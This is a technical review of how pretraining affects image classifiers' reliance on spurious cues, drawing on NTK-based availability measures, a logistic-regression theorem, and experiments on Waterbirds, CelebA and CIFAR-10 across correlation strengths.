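Availability thus depends on the network's current weights as well as on the image. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that when several features predict the label, a network may mainly strengthen one of them, which tends to be the one that was easiest to read from the untrained network. Pretraining replaces the random starting weights, so it can change which feature that is. *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?* (2024) reports that pretrained networks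 learned what the target task required quickly and directly, while networks trained from scratch also picked up irrelevant information and discarded it later.

Pretraining can also make a useful feature less available. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks suppress features they do not use for classification, sometimes even when those features predict the label perfectly. A feature that does not help distinguish ImageNet's classes could therefore be harder to extract after pretraining than before.

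Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues suggest that pretraining changes availability, but their comparison is weak evidence. They compared a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 that kept its ImageNet weights except in a new last layer. The networks also differed in size and in how many layers were trained on Waterbirds, so the starting weights may not explain the result.

### Measuring availability with the neural tangent kernel

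*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the paper behind the dog-and-cat comparison, includes a more direct test. Lim, Kim and Moon measure availability with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network with a single output, the kernel is a table with one row and one column for every training image. Each entry describes how much a small training step on one image changes the network's output for another. If a step on one picture of a lake also changes the output for other pictures of lakes, the entries for those pairs are large. The network then learns quickly to treat lakes alike, because training on each lake picture helps with the rest.

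Such a table can be split mathematically into separate patterns across the images, called eigenvectors, or eigenfunctions when they extend to all possible images. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which sets how fast the network learns it. In the simplest case, where the kernel stays constant and the loss is the squared error, the error that remains in pattern i after training time t is

initial error × e^(−η · λᵢ · t)

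where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the eigenvalue (not the correlation strength). A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue reaches the same relative error in a tenth of the time.

Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks, patterns that correspond to larger clusters of similar images have larger eigenvalues, if the clusters are otherwise comparable. In a biased dataset, the largest clusters consist of images in which the cue and label agree. Lim and colleagues also showed that the patterns for larger clusters can keep more influence on the output after training, because images within a cluster vary. A network can therefore fit the counterexamples in its training set and still misclassify new ones.

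The kernel of a real network changes as it learns. Shan and Bordelon describe in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) how it comes to align with the task, which makes the patterns the task requires faster to learn. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that a network pretrained on one task can therefore learn a related task efficiently. ImageNet pretraining should thus make features that distinguish ImageNet's classes more available.

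To measure the availability of a particular labelling of the images, Lim and colleagues calculate

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

K is the kernel, and g is a list of labels, +1 or −1, one for each image. The numerator is large when a training step on one image moves the output in the same direction for images with the same sign and in the opposite direction for images with the opposite sign. The denominator removes the effect of the sizes of g and K. Lim and colleagues calculate A once for the true labels and once for the labels a network relying on the shortcut would give, then compare the two values.

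### Dogs, cats and birds

In the dog-and-cat dataset that Lim and colleagues used, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs in the training images are dark, and the other animals are brightly coloured. In the test images, colour doesn't predict the animal. A network trained on this data correctly labelled 94% of the dark dogs in the test images, but it also labelled 77% of the bright cats as dogs. Lim and colleagues therefore defined the shortcut label as "dark cat" against everything else, which combines colour with some information about the animal.

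They then trained ResNet-18 from random weights and from ImageNet weights. In the from-scratch network, the shortcut label had higher availability than the true label both early and late in training, and the test predictions depended on the shortcut. In the pretrained network, the true label had higher availability throughout, and the predictions depended more on the animal. This is what the mechanism predicts. However, the paper shows the comparison only as curves for one dataset and gives no numbers for the size of the difference or how much it varies between runs.

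The same paper found no such reversal on Waterbirds or CelebA. In an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut label was still slightly more available than the true label, by an average of between 0.015 and 0.026 on a measure that cannot exceed 1. On Waterbirds, the network recognised 93% of the waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. ImageNet contains many birds, so related classes in the pretraining data are not enough to make the core feature more available than the shortcut. The paper does not give the same measurement for a network trained from scratch on the standard Waterbirds images, so pretraining may still have narrowed the gap.

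Availability also does not always predict which cue a network ends up using. In another test, Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained ResNet-18 from scratch. The background had lower availability than the true label, yet the network's final predictions were closer to the background. Landbirds are the majority, and the network had first learned to label every image as a landbird. That answer matches the true label more often than it matches the background, which made the true label look more available.

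### When ImageNet does not contain the core feature

The dog-and-cat result has two possible explanations. Pretraining on ImageNet may teach general features, such as shapes and body parts, that help with many tasks, or it may help mainly because the network has already learned to recognise dogs and cats. Researchers could test this by removing all dogs and cats from ImageNet, pretraining again and repeating the comparison, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did with classes related to CIFAR-10. If the true label stayed more available than the shortcut, general features would be the better explanation.

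Under this mechanism, the effect of pretraining should depend on the target task. If the network has learned the core feature or something close to it from ImageNet, pretraining should reduce reliance on the cue. If it has learned neither the core feature nor the cue, general features might make both easier to extract, and the network's relative reliance on them could stay the same. If training on ImageNet has made the cue easier to extract than the core feature, pretraining should increase reliance on the cue.

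ImageNet features can help with subjects very different from those usually found in ImageNet. They helped on the satellite images used by Izmailov and colleagues, but the satellite dataset has no clear spurious cue.

Medical scans are a harder test. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks to detect lung masses in 500 CT images, starting from random weights, ImageNet weights or weights from RadImageNet, a large collection of medical images that includes CT scans. They added a cue to a chosen share of the training images that showed a mass, then to every image in the shifted test set that did not show one. One cue was a small tag with letters and another was a slight smoothing of the image.

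As the cue became more common among the training images with a mass, the ImageNet-pretrained network's AUC on the shifted test set fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for the tag and from 0.70 to 0.01 for smoothing. An AUC of 0.02 means the network almost always ranks an image without a mass above one with a mass. Networks that started from random weights declined about as much, so ImageNet pretraining gave little or no protection. RadImageNet weights helped more, with the AUC falling to 0.22 for the tag and from 0.83 to 0.60 for smoothing.

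This pattern fits the mechanism, since RadImageNet's images are much closer to the target task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class overlap, because the two collections also differ in which cues they make easy to extract. If the cue appears in every training image with a mass and in no others, there are no counterexamples to correct the network, whatever its starting weights.

Juodelyte and colleagues found another reason to be careful with from-scratch comparisons. On a set of chest X-rays in which only 30% of the images showed a mass, networks trained from random weights seemed unaffected by the cue because they were labelling the images as having no mass. A network that has learned neither the core feature nor the cue can look robust because its performance is already too poor to drop much further.

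Some evidence also suggests that ImageNet pretraining can make a cue easier to extract. Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* that removing fine detail from the ImageNet pictures before pretraining made networks rely less on image noise as a cue. *ModelDiff* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, pretraining removed ResNet-50's sensitivity to the colour yellow but made it sensitive to human faces.

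### How long the advantage lasts

Starting weights affect which feature a network learns first, but fine-tuning continues after that and can undo the advantage. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this with two stages of training on CIFAR-10. They overlaid each picture with one of ten textures, one for each class. In the first stage, the texture matched the class in only 10% of the pictures, which is no better than chance. In the second stage, it was highly predictive. They then tested the networks on pictures in which texture and object indicated different classes:

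| | Chose the object's class | Chose the texture's class |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| After one pass through the second stage | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| After 48 passes | 0% | 100% |

The figures are averages over a small convolutional network and ResNet-18. Both were first trained on data in which the texture was useless. Most of the benefit of that training disappeared after one pass through data in which the texture was useful.

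The first stage prepared the networks much less well than ImageNet pretraining usually does. By the end of it, they recognised fewer than a third of the objects, so using the texture could still correct many errors. Better object features might preserve the advantage for longer, but fine-tuning can also damage the features a network starts with. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* separates learning the cue from forgetting the core feature, and finds that the earlier parts of a network typically contribute more to learning the cue, while the later parts account for most of the forgetting. Pretraining can supply the core feature, but whether the network keeps using it depends on the fine-tuning data.

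## The argument that pretraining does not correct a biased dataset

Cohen-Wang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) argue that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining can help a network handle kinds of images missing from its fine-tuning data, but cannot correct for biases caused by misleading patterns in that data. If they are right, ImageNet pretraining should give little protection from spurious correlations.

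Pretraining helps much more on some datasets than on others. The researchers compared 78 classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that others had pretrained on different data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They tested all of them on two other datasets with the same classes: ImageNet Sketch, which contains sketches, and ImageNet-V2, which contains photographs much like the originals. On the sketches, some pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness, meaning accuracy on the new dataset beyond what their ImageNet accuracy predicts. On ImageNet-V2, none had more than 1.80 percentage points of it. The largest network had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion image-text pairs, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the small gains on ImageNet-V2.

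### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of distribution shift. In an in-support shift, every image in the shifted data could plausibly have appeared in the training data, and only the frequencies change. In their example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If these proportions are later reversed, a network that relies on the setting will make many mistakes, even though it has seen cats outdoors and dogs indoors.

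A shift is out-of-support if some of the new images could not plausibly have come from the training distribution. If all the training photographs were taken during the day and the test photographs at night, the network has to extrapolate. Pretraining could help here by supplying features that don't depend on the lighting.

Waterbirds is an in-support shift by this definition, because its training set includes both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Most research on spurious cues uses datasets like this, where a few training examples break the correlation. According to the rule of thumb, pretraining should not help with these datasets.

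### The logistic-regression theorem

The theoretical support for the rule comes from logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers and each label y is +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies the inputs by a list of weights w, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and predicts the label with the same sign as the score. Training minimises the logistic loss, summed over the training examples:

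L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y · w·x))

Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the training inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, so that there are some directions in which the training data never vary. The second is that the loss has a minimum at some finite set of weights. They then prove that gradient descent, with a suitable learning rate, converges to

ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W)

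where w* depends only on the training data. The proof has four main steps:

1. The correction from each training example is that example's input multiplied by a number. Every correction therefore lies in W.
2. The part of the weights perpendicular to W never changes, because no correction points in that direction.
3. Within W, the loss is strictly convex (it curves upwards in every direction), so it has only one minimum there. Gradient descent reaches it from any start.
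4. Inputs in W have no component perpendicular to W, so the unchanged part of the weights has no effect on their scores.

After training, a classifier that started from pretrained weights and one that started from random weights therefore give identical scores to every input in W. Their scores can differ only on inputs that vary in a direction in which the training data does not vary.

### An illustration with two features

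The following numbers are invented. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that the classifier receives two features, each +1 or −1. The core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and the spurious cue 95% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent. Out of 1,000 training images, we would expect:

| | Cue agrees with label | Cue disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
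| Core feature agrees with label | 855 | 45 |
| Core feature disagrees with label | 95 | 5 |

For independent features like these, the weight that minimises the loss is the log-odds of the feature being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). The core feature's weight is therefore ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and the cue's is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Both features vary in the training data, so gradient descent reaches these weights from any starting point, even if pretraining gave the core feature a large weight and the cue none.

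The cue has the larger weight, so the classifier follows it whenever the two features conflict. It therefore makes the same predictions as a classifier that uses only the cue, and is 95% accurate on ordinary test data and 50% accurate once the cue is random. Following the cue is also the best policy for data like the training set, because the features conflict in 140 of the 1,000 images and the cue is right in 95 of those 140.

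Now add a third feature that is 1 in photographs taken at night and 0 otherwise, and suppose that all the training images show daytime. Every correction to this feature's weight is multiplied by the feature's value, which is always 0 in training, so the weight stays where it started. If the starting weight were 6, it would outweigh the other two features together, and the classifier would give every night photograph the same label. If pretraining had set the weight to 0, the classifier would work as well at night as by day. The starting weight matters here because the training data contain no information about night.

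The same reasoning applies to a dataset without counterexamples, where the core feature and the cue have the same value in every training image. Such data determine only the sum of the two features' weights. Training leaves the difference between the weights at its starting value, and that difference alone determines the prediction when the features conflict in a test image. This shift is out-of-support, and suitable starting weights could give complete protection.

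### Better features can change the result

The theorem compares different starting weights for the same features. But ImageNet pretraining also changes the features, because the layers below the last one extract different information from the image.

If pretraining raises the core feature's agreement with the label from 90% to 98%, the feature's best weight rises to ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, which is more than the cue's 2.94. The classifier then follows the core feature whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy is 98% whether or not the cue is random. This happens even though the cue is as predictive in the training data as before. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of protection, because it holds the features fixed.

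If the improvement raised the core feature's reliability to only 94%, the feature's weight would be 2.75 and the classifier would still follow the cue every time. The classifier switches abruptly from the cue to the core feature because the example has only two features with two values each. A real network combines many features of varying strength, so its reliance on the cue would probably change more gradually.

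Waterbirds leaves plenty of room for such an improvement. Izmailov and colleagues found that ImageNet features, without fine-tuning, identify the birds far more reliably than the features of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Experiments are needed to show whether they are reliable enough to outweigh a background that predicts the correct label 95% of the time.

### Four artificial shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their rule by modifying ImageNet in four ways:

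| Shift | Kind | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In-support | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint |
| Class frequencies | In-support | 500 classes appear with a total probability of 20%, the other 500 with 80% | The proportions are reversed |
| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | No added tint | All have a random tint |
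| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright | Upside down |

A tinted image blends 75% original picture with 25% solid colour. In the first shift, the tint is a spurious cue. The second shift has no such cue, but a network can still do badly by learning to favour the common classes.

All the networks were ViT-B/32s, transformers that cut the image into patches of 32×32 pixels. To fit the from-scratch line, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one network for 100 passes through the data and tested it at points between the 50th and 85th passes. They compared it with networks that started from either CLIP's or AugReg's pretrained weights. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and AugReg came from a study of how to train vision transformers.

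They fine-tuned all layers but prepared the last one in different ways. They fine-tuned some networks right away and used linear probing first on others. For CLIP, they also tried building the last layer from text descriptions of the classes, which produces a working classifier before any fine-tuning, called a zero-shot classifier.

The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flipped images, but close to none on the spurious tint and the changed class frequencies. Preparing the last layer did not help with the latter two, which are in-support shifts. Effective robustness stayed near zero at most other strengths of these two biases.

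The spurious tint is the most relevant of the four because it is a known cue with known counterexamples, but it has far more counterexamples than Waterbirds. Half of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images had a random tint, so even a network trained from scratch could learn to recognise objects without the cue from about 640,000 images, compared with 240 in Waterbirds. Better starting features help more when the target dataset is small, so the tint experiment may understate how much they could help on Waterbirds.

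### Splitting natural shifts in two

Natural shifts usually include both familiar and unfamiliar images, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions) into in-support and out-of-support images. For each collection, they trained a classifier to distinguish its images from ImageNet's and used the classifier's confidence to estimate how much more likely an image was under one distribution than the other. They counted an image as in-support if it was at least a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted collection.

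| Collection | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then calculated effective robustness on each part for the same 55 pretrained networks. For the sketches and the renditions, it was low on the in-support images and much higher on the out-of-support ones. This could be partly because the out-of-support images are harder and leave more room for improvement. When they reweighted the images to match the two parts in difficulty, the gap shrank but remained large.

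The in-support result for sketches rests on only 162 images, so the 95% margin of error for a single network's accuracy can be nearly eight percentage points either way. Every network is tested on the same images, so averaging over 55 networks reduces this error less than it would if each were tested on different ones.

Effective robustness was very low on both parts of ImageNet-V2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops because more of the images are hard, and that extrapolation isn't the main difficulty because the collection looks so much like ImageNet. This is plausible, but it also means that networks may fail for reasons other than poor extrapolation even when a classifier can tell two collections apart.

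These splits are weaker evidence about spurious cues than the tint experiment, because nobody planted a cue in the three collections and a network can fail on a familiar-looking image for reasons other than a spurious cue. But they make it less likely that the pattern occurs only with artificial tints.

### Combining pretraining with last-layer retraining

If pretraining helps with extrapolation and other methods help with biases, combining them should help a network that faces both problems. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the satellite images that Izmailov and colleagues also used. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, so the network has to extrapolate to later years. It also has to do well in every region.

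One experiment tested two methods with a ResNet-50: starting from CLIP weights, and retraining the last layer to correct for the imbalance between regions. Each method gave some effective robustness over ResNet-50s trained from scratch, and the combination gave the most. An image counted as corrected if, over 64 runs, the original network often got it wrong and the improved one usually got it right. The two methods corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

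This fits the idea that the methods address different problems, but doesn't cleanly separate those problems. The images used for last-layer retraining came from outside the training period, so retraining may also have helped with the later years. The dataset also lacks a clear spurious cue.

A follow-up on CIFAR-10 did include a cue. In the training set, 80% of the pictures had a tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint. The test pictures had random tints and a black border that was absent from training. The alternative to pretraining was to train on random tints only, which makes tint useless as a cue. Combining this with CLIP weights gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, though not the highest effective robustness. The sets of pictures that the two methods corrected overlapped more, probably because every test picture had both a misleading tint and a border.

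### Sixty-four edited faces

The most practical experiment uses CelebA, where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender is a spurious cue for hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a small dataset without this bias. They used an image-editing model on pictures of women to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, because the model also tended to alter things like skin tone and eye colour. They then paired each original with its edited copy, which differed in little except hair colour.

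They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on either the full CelebA dataset or 64 edited images. To fit the from-scratch line, they trained 100 ResNet-50s on random subsets of CelebA, from 5% of the dataset to all of it. The pretrained network fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness relative to this line. The same network fine-tuned on the 64 edited images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though those images included no men.

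Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also had substantial effective robustness, but their accuracy was much lower, even with many more examples, and they generalised less well from women to men. So the unbiased data helped with or without pretraining, but with pretraining, very few images were enough. Choosing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked with 64 images, though less well than editing.

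A difference in training length complicates the comparison between the two fine-tuning datasets. The CLIP network started as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already recognise hair colour. Fine-tuning on 64 images took 16 passes with the whole dataset in a single batch, or only 16 updates. CelebA's standard training set of 162,770 images would require about 5,000 to 41,000 updates at the batch sizes that Cohen-Wang and colleagues considered. The network trained on 64 images therefore had far less opportunity to move from its starting point, and some of its robustness may come from CLIP rather than from the unbiased data. Fine-tuning the same network for 16 updates on ordinary CelebA images would help separate the two explanations.

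### If the loss has no finite minimum

The theorem's second assumption fails if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because scaling up those weights always reduces it. This often happens in practice, since a large network can fit a training set as small as Waterbirds almost perfectly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights of a linear classifier then keep growing, and that their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that, for almost all such datasets, this direction is the same whatever the starting weights.

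In the long run, starting weights would matter even less than they do in the theorem, because the part perpendicular to W stays the same size while the rest grows without limit. But the size of the weights grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so real training stops long before the starting weights become irrelevant. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the size of the weights.

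Weight decay, which keeps weights small, gives the loss a minimum again. But it also shrinks the part of the weights that training does not change in the theorem, so with enough training the starting weights would lose their influence on unfamiliar inputs as well.

Perfect separation also means that a reliable core feature is not always enough to make a classifier ignore a spurious cue, at least when data are scarce. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, simulated data in which the core feature alone could classify every example correctly, a spurious cue was right 90% of the time, and the other 1,024 features were noise. Logistic regression still gave the cue considerable weight until it had thousands of training examples. With few examples, it could use the noise to fit each one where the cue was wrong, much as a network can memorise them.

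### Directions are not the same as kinds of image

The rule of thumb doesn't always match the theorem, because the theorem is about directions in which the training inputs vary, while the rule of thumb is about images that could plausibly have appeared in training.

If there are fewer training images than features, the images cannot vary in every direction. Sixty-four images span at most 64 directions, and a typical network produces hundreds or thousands of features. Even a test image of a kind that is common in the training data will then usually have some component outside W, so the starting weights can affect its score.

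An out-of-support input can still lie inside W. Suppose the training photographs include snowy scenes and night scenes but no snowy night scenes. A snowy night scene is then out-of-support, but a linear classifier may represent it as the sum of two familiar features, which lies inside W. According to the theorem, starting weights can't matter there. An out-of-support shift therefore makes it possible for pretraining to help but doesn't guarantee it.

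### When fine-tuning changes the features

Full fine-tuning keeps changing the network's features, and logistic regression can't represent this change. Researchers have studied the simplest model that can, a diagonal linear network. Its output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but each input's coefficient is the product of two trained weights, one in each layer. The larger these weights already are, the faster training can change the coefficient.

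*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) derives which solution such a network finds if it fits both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data exactly. Among all the sets of coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the lowest total cost. For a single feature with coefficient b, the cost is

s · q(2b/s), with s = |b_pre| + γ²

where b_pre is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, γ is the size to which the second layer's weights are reset before fine-tuning, and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

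Suppose γ² = 0.1 and either of two features could fit the data with a coefficient of 1. Suppose also that pretraining gave the first feature a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0. The penalty for using the first feature in fine-tuning is then 0.86, while the penalty for using the second is 4.19, almost five times as large. Fine-tuning therefore favours the feature that pretraining used, even though both fit the data equally well.

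Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended this result to a wider range of starting weights. The solution depends strongly on pretraining under some settings and not at all under others. They found that starting pretraining with small weights in the earlier layer allows a network to reuse its pretrained features and still refine them. The same settings affected how well ResNets generalised on CIFAR-100 and on pictures of house numbers.

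Pretraining can also reduce the amount of data that fine-tuning needs. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies tasks that depend on only a few of the inputs. If pretraining has picked out relevant inputs, with the right signs, fine-tuning needs about as many examples as a method that is given the pretrained selection explicitly. This could matter for biased datasets, which have few counterexamples to the spurious correlation.

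None of these three analyses includes a spurious cue, so they don't establish that pretraining protects against one. They also agree with the theorem in that starting weights matter only when several solutions fit the data. But several solutions usually do fit when a large network is fine-tuned on a small dataset.

### If training stops early

The theorem describes where gradient descent ends up but not how quickly it gets there. In the two-feature illustration, suppose that pretraining leaves the core feature with a weight of 3 and the cue with a weight of 0. At a learning rate of 1 on the average loss, the core feature keeps the larger weight for about the first 25 steps. During those steps, the classifier follows the core feature and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the cue is random. It then switches to the cue, and its ordinary accuracy rises to 95% while its accuracy with a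 random cue falls to 50%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real networks. When they fine-tuned the zero-shot CLIP classifier with a low learning rate or for only a few passes, it had substantial effective robustness even under the spurious tint. These settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted images, so they considered them unreasonable and instead chose settings by accuracy on the ordinary images. This method is realistic for someone without shifted data, but it favours networks that have made full use of the cue.

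They limit their claim to full fine-tuning for the same reason. Networks that receive no fine-tuning, or only a new last layer, are often more robust but less accurate on ordinary data. Combining a zero-shot classifier with its fine-tuned version can improve robustness even when the fine-tuning dataset is biased, because the zero-shot classifier never learned from it.

### Applying the results to ImageNet weights

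The experiments with a known cue don't directly test whether ImageNet weights protect convolutional networks. The tint experiment uses ViT-B/32 transformers, with ImageNet as the target task rather than the pretraining task. The CelebA experiment uses a ViT-B/32 with CLIP weights. The 55 networks in the natural-shift tests include convolutional designs such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, but those tests have no identified cue. Applying the rule to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet on Waterbirds is therefore an extrapolation.

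Better features also make little difference on CelebA. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 85% for a network that started from random weights and 88.3% for one that started from ImageNet weights. If ImageNet pretraining barely improves the core feature, both the theorem and the better-features account predict little protection. CLIP weights may differ from ImageNet weights in this respect, but the CelebA result still only weakly distinguishes the two accounts.

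Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA in what they call a preliminary comparison. Pretraining improved performance but did not significantly close the gap to their own method, which was trained from scratch and models what the images in each class look like. They don't report how much of the improvement exceeded what higher ordinary accuracy would predict, so pretraining may have added no effective robustness.

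The rule of thumb is about effective robustness, so it means only that a pretrained network is no less sensitive to a bias than an equally accurate network trained from scratch. The pretrained network can still make fewer mistakes when the cue no longer predicts the label.

ImageNet pretraining probably raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues trained ResNets from scratch that had an ordinary accuracy of 88.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%. ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s in the studies by Sagawa, Izmailov, Kirichenko and their colleagues had worst-group accuracies between 60.0% and 74.9%. Comparisons across papers are unreliable, but even the smallest gap, 27.8 points, is nearly twice the 14.9-point spread among the pretrained networks. Whether pretraining also gives effective robustness is harder to determine, because the pretrained networks in two of those studies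 had ordinary accuracies of 97% to 98%, well above those of the from-scratch ResNets.

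## How the effect varies with correlation strength

Almost all the Waterbirds results so far come from training data with a correlation strength of 95%. Pretraining might help more or less at other strengths, because the strength determines how many training images a network gets wrong if it relies on the background. With n training images and a correlation strength of p, there are n(1 − p) counterexamples:

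| Correlation strength | Counterexamples in 5,000 images | Counterexamples in 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 50 | 500 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the correlation from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the counterexamples. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land at 95%, and would have about 11 at 99% with the same proportions of waterbirds and landbirds.

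A dataset of 50,000 images in which the cue matches the label 99% of the time has 500 counterexamples, the same number as a dataset of 5,000 images in which it matches 90% of the time. But following the cue is wrong for only 1% of images in the larger dataset, compared with 10% in the smaller one, so the core feature can correct predictions for a smaller share of images in the larger dataset. The number of counterexamples matters too, because a network can memorise a few dozen without learning anything general from them.

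### The switching point

Repeating the two-feature calculation at other correlation strengths, again with invented numbers, gives a rough idea of where pretraining could help. The classifier in that calculation uses whichever feature agrees with the label more often, so it switches to the spurious cue once the correlation strength exceeds the core feature's reliability.

Suppose that the core feature is 90% reliable in a network trained from scratch and that pretraining raises this to 98%. With 5,000 training images at a strength of 95%, following the cue causes 250 errors. Following the core feature causes 500 errors in the from-scratch network but only 100 in the pretrained one, so the first network follows the cue and the second follows the core feature. At 99%, following the cue causes only 50 errors, and both networks do so. Their accuracy on test images with a random cue would be:

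| Correlation strength | From scratch | Pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| 95% | 50% | 98% | 48 points |
| 99% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

At a correlation strength of 85%, neither network follows the spurious cue, and the pretrained one's only advantage is that it recognises the object better. Pretraining protects against the cue only between 90% and 98%. Above 98%, pretraining makes no difference, even though the pretrained network's core feature is as good as it is at lower correlations.

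Real networks probably have no sharp switching point, but the ImageNet-pretrained networks that Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds relied more on the background as the correlation grew. With grey backgrounds, all the networks scored about 94% on their worst group. If their bird features are roughly that reliable, the standard Waterbirds dataset is close to the switching point. Small differences in training could then have large effects, which might partly explain why published worst-group accuracies vary so much.

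### When there are no counterexamples

A correlation strength of 100% is a special case because the training data no longer show which feature the label refers to. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Every image would keep the same label if the task changed from classifying birds to classifying backgrounds.

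When bird type and background are perfectly correlated, the training data contain no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so testing on these groups is an out-of-support shift. Pretraining could therefore help if the pretrained weights favour the bird over the background.

The bird and the background must fit the training labels equally well, though. If the network can recognise only 98% of the training birds but all of the backgrounds, the background still fits the labels better, and the network will come to rely on it with enough training. Large networks can usually fit every image in a dataset as small as Waterbirds, but they may do so partly by memorising the difficult birds.

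The two kinds of shift are also less distinct in practice than by definition. Five counterexamples among 5,000 images would make the shift in-support, but a network would learn little from them.

### The same networks at two strengths

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* contains one of the few comparisons of pretrained and from-scratch networks at more than one correlation strength. Tsoy and Konstantinov used Waterbirds and CelebA with their usual cues (background and gender, respectively), and CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit blended into the upper-left corner of the image. The digit made up a quarter of the blend for the weak watermark and three quarters for the strong one.

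Each dataset started as a clean version in which the cue doesn't predict the label. Either 15/16 or 127/128 of the images were then replaced with versions in which the cue matches the label. Some of the remaining images also match by chance, so the correlation strengths are slightly higher than these fractions: about 94.4% and 99.3% for CIFAR-10, and 96.9% and 99.6% for the other two datasets. The Waterbirds training set, with 5,994 images here, would contain about 187 counterexamples at the lower strength and 23 at the higher one.

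The researchers tested four networks. ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T are small versions of designs introduced earlier, VGG-11 is an older convolutional network without ResNet's added connections, and DeiT-Ti is a small transformer. They trained one copy of each network on the clean data and another on the biased data, then tested both on clean images. They measured the damage done by the cue as the increase in error when a network was trained on the biased data instead of the clean data.

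The table gives this increase in percentage points, calculated from the published error rates. The fine-tuned networks started from ImageNet weights. The gap is the increase for networks trained from scratch minus the increase for fine-tuned networks.

| Cue and network | Fine-tuned, 15/16 | From scratch, 15/16 | Gap | Fine-tuned, 127/128 | From scratch, 127/128 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
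| Weak watermark, DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Weak watermark, ResNet-18 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 28.4 | 21.2 |
| Weak watermark, VGG-11 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 39.4 | 17.1 |
| Strong watermark, DeiT-Ti | 5.2 | 22.9 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 44.6 | 30.5 |
| Strong watermark, ResNet-18 | 7.2 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 41.4 | 20.4 |
| Strong watermark, VGG-11 | 19.1 | 21.7 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 50.5 | 5.3 |
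| Background, ResNet-18 | 6.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 29.6 | 13.5 |
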